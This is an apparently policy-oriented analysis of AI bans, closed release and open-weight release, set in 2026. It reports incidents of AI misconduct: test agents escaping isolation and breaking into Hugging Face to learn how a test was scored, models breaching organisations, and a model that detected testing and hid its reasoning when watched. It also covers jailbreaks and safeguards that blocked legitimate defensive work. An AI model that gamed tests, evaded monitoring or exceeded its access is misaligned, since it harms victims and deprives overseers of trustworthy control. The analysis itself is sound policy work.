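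The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Hendrycks and colleagues predict similar suspicion under an unverified AI treaty.

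A ban on large training runs should be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, because a frontier data centre is hard to disguise, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. A ban on AI research would be more like the ban on biological weapons, because a small team working on algorithms could be as hard to identify as a small team working on pathogens.

An AI ban would be harder to make work than the Biological Weapons Convention, for two reasons. First, the temptation to cheat is greater, because advanced AI has enormous commercial and military value, while biological weapons were of limited use to a country that already had nuclear weapons. Second, the convention could survive large-scale Soviet cheating because the programme did not give Moscow a decisive advantage over its rivals, but a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one cheater succeeded.

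### What happens when the ban ends

Even a ban that everyone obeyed could lead to a jump in capabilities when it ended, if chips and ideas accumulated while labs were unable to use them for training.

If AI methods became three times as efficient each year during a five-year halt to large training runs, the rate in an estimate MIRI's researchers use, they would be 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient by the end. If the world's stock of AI chips also doubled in power each year, a rate chosen for illustration, it would be 32 times as powerful. Developers could then resume large training runs with nearly 7,800 times as much effective compute as before the halt. A research ban that cut the yearly gain in efficiency to a factor of 1.1 would reduce this to about 52 times. If governments also stopped the stock of chips from growing, developers would have 1.6 times as much effective compute as before the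 halt.

Without a ban, effective compute would have increased at least this much over five years, but labs would have built intermediate models along the way. Researchers could have studied each one, and society would have had time to adjust. Governments could recover some of that time by raising the limit in steps and testing the models at each step. They could do this only if the ban ended by agreement, because a country that withdrew would have no reason to go slowly.

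### Powers for governments

Ball's worst fear is a state in which a small group controls advanced AI, a protected middle class lives off its connections to that group, and most people have little influence over their own lives. He thinks many forms of AI regulation, including licensing, would make this more likely.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that states already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Today a ban could work without restricting ordinary people, because cutting-edge AI needs a huge number of chips.

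This reply works only while that remains true, so it depends on the research ban. It also does not answer Ball's point about licensing. Under MIRI's plan, no official could hand a superintelligence to favoured companies, because nobody would have one. But the Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get a federal charter to build advanced AI, which would give officials more to hand out.

Tegmark would limit the regulator's discretion by starting with a single requirement, that a company make a convincing quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government. Ball worries that regulators with a broader remit would reject useful systems for threatening jobs, and Tegmark concedes that such decisions could become very political.

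### The cost of lost benefits

Castro, in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, argues that a ban based on speculation would halt scientific progress and weaken the American economy and national security. He would instead rely on incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Persuasion's *the misguided panic about superintelligence* argues that an AI that can design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against every such virus. Ball expects that by about 2030 an AI will have largely solved mathematics and will write better code than any person, without threatening humanity. He fears that a ban would prohibit such an AI because it would meet the legal definition of superintelligence.

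Castro also calls today's AI systems tools rather than autonomous threats. That claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken their restrictions. He is right that a ban would lose benefits, but exemptions would reduce the loss. MIRI's draft exempts specialised systems, and Tegmark is enthusiastic about one of them, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. With such exemptions, a ban would mainly hinder work that needs more capable general models.

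Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he takes the harm of delaying AI seriously.

The longer a ban lasts, the more it must lower the risk of human extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that more advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A five-year ban would then result in 50 million more deaths, about 0.6 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. A 30-year ban would have to lower it by about 3.7 points.

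Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90 per cent if regulation stays this light, so for him even the 30-year ban is an easy choice. Ball answered 0.01 per cent when the debate's host asked for his probability of doom, but later said he had made up the figure on the spot because he finds the question unserious. If the true figure is close to that, even a fully effective ban could not remove enough risk to justify the lost lives.

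### Whether governments would enact it

A ban is less valuable if governments are unlikely to adopt it, but that does not make it harmful if they do. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made some AI safety law more likely in the United States. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither they nor Amodei asked for a ban, and Congress could pass a much milder law instead.

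Ball doubts that countries would cooperate on a ban. Browne thinks they could, since no state gains from a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the US cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation. So far the US has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the two countries would need far more trust or fear to inspect each other's data centres.

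### When a leaky ban is worse than none

An illustrative example shows how likely a ban must be to work before it is worth enacting. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20 per cent with no ban, 5 per cent under an effective ban and 25 per cent under a leaky one. If *w* is the chance that the ban is effective, the expected risk in per cent after enacting it is

5*w* + 25(1 − *w*) = 25 − 20*w*

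This is below 20 only if *w* is greater than 25 per cent. The break-even depends heavily on how bad the leaky case is:

| Risk under a leaky ban | Chance of being effective at which the ban breaks even |
|---|---|
| 18% | None: the ban lowers risk even if it leaks |
| 20% | 0% |
| 22% | 12% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 57% |

Deterrence could make a leaky ban either safer or more dangerous. If rivals reliably sabotaged secret projects, the risk under a leaky ban might fall from 25 to 22 per cent, and the ban would need only a 12 per cent chance of being effective. If the sabotage started a nuclear war, the risk could be far higher than 25 per cent.

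Even an effective ban would reduce risk less if capabilities jumped when it ended. If the jump raised the risk under an effective ban from 5 to 10 per cent, the break-even would rise from 25 to 33 per cent. Lost benefits also raise the break-even. With the original risks, the benefits lost in the medical example raise it from 25 to about 28 per cent for a five-year ban and to about 43 per cent for a 30-year ban.

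Under the same assumptions about risk, a verified ban can therefore be justified even when a unilateral one is not. If we keep the original risks and ignore lost benefits, a unilateral ban with a 10 per cent chance of being effective would raise the expected risk from 20 to 23 per cent, while a verified ban with a 60 per cent chance would lower it to 13 per cent.

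## How closed release limits harm and what it hides

A lab can adopt closed release today by not publishing its weights, as Anthropic does, whereas a ban needs new laws and, to work well, a treaty. Closed release gives the lab a good deal of control over what its customers do with a model, but leaves people outside the lab with very little control over the lab's own use of it.

### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

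Every request to a closed model passes through servers the developer controls, so the developer can intervene at several points. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) criticises Anthropic's restrictions on two models, but it also shows how such controls work.

The developer can choose who gets a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. At first only a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies could use it, so that they could patch their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

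Once more people have access, the developer can screen their requests. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. When the safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead. They also covered distillation, or training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation lets a rival copy some of a closed model's abilities without having its weights.

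The developer can also change a safeguard for all users at once. At first, Anthropic did not notify Fable 5 users when the distillation safeguard moved them to the weaker model. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic made the switch visible two days after the release.

Finally, the developer can withdraw the model. On 12 June Amazon warned the White House about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The government responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew both models entirely.

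Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of these controls. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that AI companies' security is not good enough to stop nation states from stealing their methods. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The fixes are an improvement, but the number of issues suggests how exposed the systems were before.

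### Misuse that monitoring caught

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed several kinds of misuse of its models, including possible biological weapons work, for which it banned accounts. It had also blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. CBS News adds that Anthropic reported the accounts involved and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

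This is good evidence that monitoring can catch serious misuse, though it comes from the company that did the monitoring. It does not show how much misuse Anthropic missed. Someone who spreads a dangerous project over many accounts, or breaks it into harmless-looking questions, is presumably harder to find. Anthropic also said only that the use "could support" weapons development, so it is unclear how close anyone was to having a weapon.

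A banned user can switch to an open-weight model, so a ban matters most when the closed model is much more capable. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. On that estimate, screening and bans keep a new capability away from determined criminals for less than a year, though that could still be long enough to patch a lot of software.

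Screening also stops some legitimate work. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's investigators, so they used open-weight models instead.

### Why these controls do little inside the lab

Account bans and request filters are designed to stop customers from causing harm, but in a loss of control the danger comes from the model, and there may be no customer involved. A lab usually runs its strongest models internally before anyone else can use them. Its staff may give a model tools, computing power and long unsupervised tasks, and may switch off the customer safeguards to measure what it can do.

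MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites happened during research, development and testing. The models involved had not reached the public, so better safeguards at release would not have helped.

OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reports on the Hugging Face case in August. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It concluded that the attack's main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.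 Senator Sanders's office gave a figure of nearly two weeks, which may count from an earlier step in the agents' escape.

Other incidents took much longer to come out:

| What happened in 2026 | When | First disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An incident occurred in a test of Google's Gemini | May | Confirmed in September | Three to five months |
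| An AI system accessed a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 days from the start of the attack |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim made the disclosure. In the Anthropic case, the public had to wait for an announcement from the company that ran the tests, which Anadolu Agency reported in July. A company that takes months to disclose a break-in by its own model may not have hidden anything, because it may not have known, but taking that long to notice is also a serious problem.

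Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and all of them became public. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Most of these may be minor, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the attack lacked two main elements of a takeover, because the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large differences, so the incident is weak evidence that models will attempt a takeover, but it is much stronger evidence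 that a lab can fail to notice what hundreds of its agents are doing.

Holding the weights helps a lab respond, but only if it notices the problem in time. OpenAI could move to contain its agents once it knew they were responsible.

### What outsiders cannot see

People outside a lab learn about an unreleased model mainly from what the lab chooses to tell them. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Outsiders could not have discovered this capability by testing the models on sale.

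Holding models back for longer widens this gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that delaying public release does not slow capability growth inside the lab. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If the companies act on that view, the public will be safer from misuse of those models but will know less about what the labs have.

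Westover argues that rules that block dangerous releases give companies less reason to release their models or to run tests in which the models might behave badly. This could leave everyone else with a false sense of security.

Inviting outside testers to examine a closed model helps only partly. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests did not show how it would behave elsewhere. Testers also read its chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

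OpenAI had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Rodriguez calls the pause admirable but says companies almost never do this, because none wants to slow down before its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let the company relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

### Who gains power and money

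A closed developer decides who may use a model and what answers they get. The Stimson Center argues that this concentrates power in a few companies and US government agencies. For example, a hidden distillation safeguard on Fable 5 let Anthropic give some users a weaker model's answers without telling them for two days.

Developers' control over closed models also gives governments a way to restrict access to them. When the US government restricted Mythos and Fable 5, foreign customers lost access. Governments that fear losing access may prefer Chinese models, which are often open-weight. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release that summer, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The public had little chance to see or challenge what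 the companies and the government agreed.

The Stimson Center accepts that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, but objects to treating restricted access as a long-term solution when the money and attention could go into patching software and strengthening other defences. Restricting access is compatible with that work, though, since early access to Mythos was meant to give infrastructure companies a head start on patching.

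Closed release also helps fund the training of stronger models. Customers can't run a closed model themselves, so they have to buy access from the developer or a company it authorises, and the prospect of more such income attracts investors. Closed release can therefore lower the risk of misuse of today's model while raising the risk of losing control of a later one.

Amodei defends this trade by arguing that rivals copy a leading lab's safety practices, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices but also try to match its speed, the net effect could be good or bad.

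### Closed release under law

Most of these weaknesses come from letting the developer decide what to test, report and delay. A law could take those decisions away from the developer while leaving the weights private. An executive order of 2 June 2026 took a small step towards this by providing for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Screening at that stage can't prevent accidents that happen during development.

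Amodei's outline of 30 November starts earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

- A company would assess risks, including weak security and monitoring, each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
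- Embedded evaluators, with roughly the access of an employee, would check the company's safety practices from inside, much as supervisors do at banks.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

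These rules address the problem that the summer's incidents exposed. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' messages before Hugging Face noticed the attack. A duty to disclose could shorten the delays in the table, depending on the deadline and whether the company had noticed the incident.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and has given METR access to assess its models and safety practices.

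Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they would have much effect. A company could technically meet a requirement for a risk report while leaving out what matters, and he says Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own use. He also says labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A legal right of access would do more to fix evaluators' limited access than to fix incomplete risk reports.

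### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. Amodei opposes recursive self-improvement without human involvement, but Yoon told TechCrunch that the proposals would let companies get dangerously close to it. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

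A simple calculation shows why a wait of 90 days delays progress by less than 90 days. The lab keeps working during the wait, only with its older model. Suppose that work with the older model goes at a fraction *s* of the speed possible with the new one. A wait of *L* days then delays the successor by

*L* × (1 − *s*)

If the new model would double the speed of research, *s* is 0.5 and a 90-day wait delays the successor by 45 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by seven. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, *s* is 0.1 and the 90-day wait delays the successor by 81 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when its new model is most useful for research, but the delay to each successor cannot exceed the wait.

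Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Under the same assumptions, a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, during which other research continued, would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

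The estimates are very uncertain, but they support Yoon. A few extra months could help fix known security problems. They would probably not be enough to solve alignment, which Lifland thinks requires many years of slower progress.

Lifland wants a delay of years, which is longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a national law would have to lead to an international agreement. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about what the US can do alone. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. Slower American releases would give Chinese labs less to copy, so the US could delay releases without losing much of its lead. This makes a national law easier to defend, but the delay would still be shorter than Lifland wants.

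### Whether regulators could tell which models to block

Westover, in an essay that Common Dreams also credits to Nathan Sheffield, objects to using safety cases to pace AI. A safety case is a company's argument that a particular model will not cause harm or escape human control. If auditors find it unconvincing, the company must stop until it addresses their concerns.

Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then probably "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also warns that stopping only dangerous deployments could come too late, and would not keep thieves from taking a lab's methods.

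The second warning applies less to Amodei's outline, which covers training and security as well as deployment. The problem of judgement applies directly, because his regulators would have to decide whether a model's safety had kept up with its capabilities, and the Astra tests suggest that they often could not tell. If they approved models whose safety they could not judge, the law could add risk by making companies and the public less cautious.

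Lifland expects disputes over these decisions too, but would still let governments block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Westover would start with simpler limits, such as making a company wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or capping the computing power it uses for that research. Regulators could enforce these limits without deciding whether any model is safe, although the limits would also slow harmless work.

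### Whether Anthropic would support its own proposals

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. He argues that large labs can afford the fixed cost of compliance but firms that make many small custom models cannot. Most of those firms would be exempt, because the plan would apply only to frontier companies. A start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the cost, which could protect existing frontier labs from competition.

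Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft is far weaker than what Amodei now proposes. According to Common Dreams, it would override certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe.

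This criticism is aimed at Anthropic rather than the outline, but it affects the chance that anything like the outline becomes law. Amodei says he intends to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills in practice, and suggests testing this by having someone write the law the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

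## What changes when anyone can download a model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because its customers never had the weights. A lab that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them or stop users from removing the model's safeguards. These two limits account for most of the difference in risk between open and closed release.

### What a lab gives up at release

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, control access to it or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it.

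Safeguards inside the model are also less reliable after release, because they are part of the weights, which users can change. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with refusals removed. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for such versions, though that count doesn't show how many people use them. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened safeguards and standard tests often missed the change.

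Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

A model can also become more capable after release. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had published about 1,000 worked examples that people could use to train an existing model, at low cost, to reason at length before answering. Anyone who had kept Llama's weights could then try to give it an ability that tests in July 2024 would not have found. A safety test at release therefore covers only what people can make the model do with the methods available at the time.

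Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which matters for loss of control as well as misuse. OpenAI could contain its own agents once it knew what they were doing, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open-weight model, and some of the people running it would take no precautions. The labs' internal models are stronger and will probably become dangerous first, but open-weight models are only months behind.

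### How far open models trail

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in the best open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put it at four months on average. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag.

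The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This rule is generous to open models, and if the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

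AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a top closed model from five months earlier.

AISI also ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by more than seven months, since it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face.

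In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best available each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
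| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, internal cyber tests in 2025 | Models from January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI concludes that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's figure does not show that it has widened again, because he used a different set of tests.

The real lag may be longer than Epoch's average. Open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, which inflates the models' scores. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host could lower the models' scores. Closed labs also hold back some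 of their strongest models, so a lab may have a capability well before the public comparison starts.

### A head start of a few months

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months, open models with a lag of *L* months are behind by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a four-month lag leaves open models a factor of 2 behind, and a seven-month lag a factor of about 3.4. When the best closed model can complete tasks that take a person 20 hours, the best open one can complete tasks that take about 6 to 10 hours. The difference is smaller if progress is slower. With the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated earlier for cyber tasks, the same lags give factors of only 1.4 to 1.8.

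A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model is therefore likely to be publicly available within months. One example is the use of security fixes to attack software. When a developer publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw and then attack people who have not yet received the update. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to its closed model Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported at the end of October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had done similar work for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the second was reported less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

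Defenders have the same few months to prepare, and some have used them well. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces figures from a study of 13 large US firms with early access to Mythos. Their disclosures of software flaws rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of 267 Chinese technology firms without access, but by only about 40 per cent relative to those of 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so some of the gain may reflect how good their security teams already were. Finding a flaw also protects users only once they install the fix.

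### Evidence of misuse

The evidence that open models could help attackers is much stronger than the evidence that they have caused serious harm. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could use GLM-5.2. These discussions show that hackers were interested, but not how many attacks followed.

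In October security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". One of the flaws was in GitLab, a software-development platform. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the month as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. The disclosures alone do not show whether anyone found the flaws with an open model, a closed model or neither. They may also be partly good news, since people can fix flaws once they are disclosed.

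Controlled tests give clearer numbers, but their results seem to conflict. The Israeli security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications and ran every model three times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind frontier US models in a joint British and American evaluation. That test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit.

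These results are compatible if open models are nearly as good as closed ones at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them, which is harder. A test by the evaluation company Vals fits this pattern. Mediafax reports that DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated company networks, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. The gap was wider in the harder network, where DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model 27.

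The evidence on biology is mostly about what models know. AISI found that leading models reached its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60 per cent. They also outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Open models have probably reached the same level since, although AISI's figures for how far open models lag in cyber do not carry over to biology. Besides knowledge, making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

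*Beyond the Binary* compares two expert reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies studied specialised design tools and found that these tools could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND studied general-purpose language models and warned that these models were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both agreed that making a biological weapon still took substantial expertise. Both reports predate the models of 2026, so their agreement is only weak reassurance now.

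### What an open model adds to an attacker's options

An open model that can help with an attack is not necessarily a new danger, because the attacker may have other help. The marginal-risk test asks how much expected harm a release adds, compared with a world where attackers have everything else they have now:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Researchers can measure this by giving similar people the same task with and without the model. In an early experiment of this kind in 2024, OpenAI randomly assigned 100 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on questions about creating a biological threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. Today's open models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about them.

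An open model gives an attacker less ability than a closed one, but the attacker can use it more freely because nobody can ban the account of a person who runs the model at home. It may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with the same budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and running a model on private hardware could cost more or less.

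A downloadable model helps some attackers more than others. A state intelligence agency may already have skilled hackers and models of its own, so it gains little. A criminal group without that expertise gains more, especially if closed developers keep their best hacking models for approved customers. The kind of attack matters too, since running thousands of hacking agents takes many chips, while asking for advice on a biological weapon takes very few.

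A new open model adds little if an equally good one is already public. This is a fair defence of a single release, but it can mislead when applied to a series of them. If each model is 25 per cent more useful to attackers than the last, ten releases make the best public model about nine times as useful, even though none of the ten added much by itself. A regulator therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest public model.

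For the same reason, if one cautious lab withholds a dangerous model and a rival publishes a similar one, attackers lose almost nothing. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, was about equally capable in general. R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch's index and Opus 4 scored 143.4, a difference well within the margin of error, though general scores do not show that R1 was equally dangerous.

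### Why defenders want open models

Estimates of marginal risk must also account for the harm that a release prevents. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open model in July because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified their analysis as an attack. They had to study hostile code, an activity that is hard to distinguish from writing it, and could not wait for a developer to approve an exception. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, identifies the open model used in this defensive work as GLM-5.2.

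More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument in a July letter. They said defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei replied that open weights seem at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Some safety research does need the weights, and AISI says this includes part of its own work.

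Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Hugging Face's difficulty came partly from a flaw in closed release, and developers of closed models could fix some of it by approving trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI already offers a specialised security model to selected customers. But small organisations may not have approval when an attack begins, and some cannot send sensitive evidence to another company.

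GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face, even though it was months behind the frontier. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a strong argument against banning existing open models, but a much weaker one for publishing every new model as soon as it is ready.

### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise in which a developer may open a model only as far as it can show is safe. Government institutes would set the risk thresholds and the tests. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was still valuable to science, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as some medical databases screen people who want patient data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they cannot download the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

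Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and first gave the model to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and have set no end date. Partners can find urgent problems in two weeks, but that is very little time to repair the world's software. Users could also later remove any safeguards that Z.ai strengthened during the delay.

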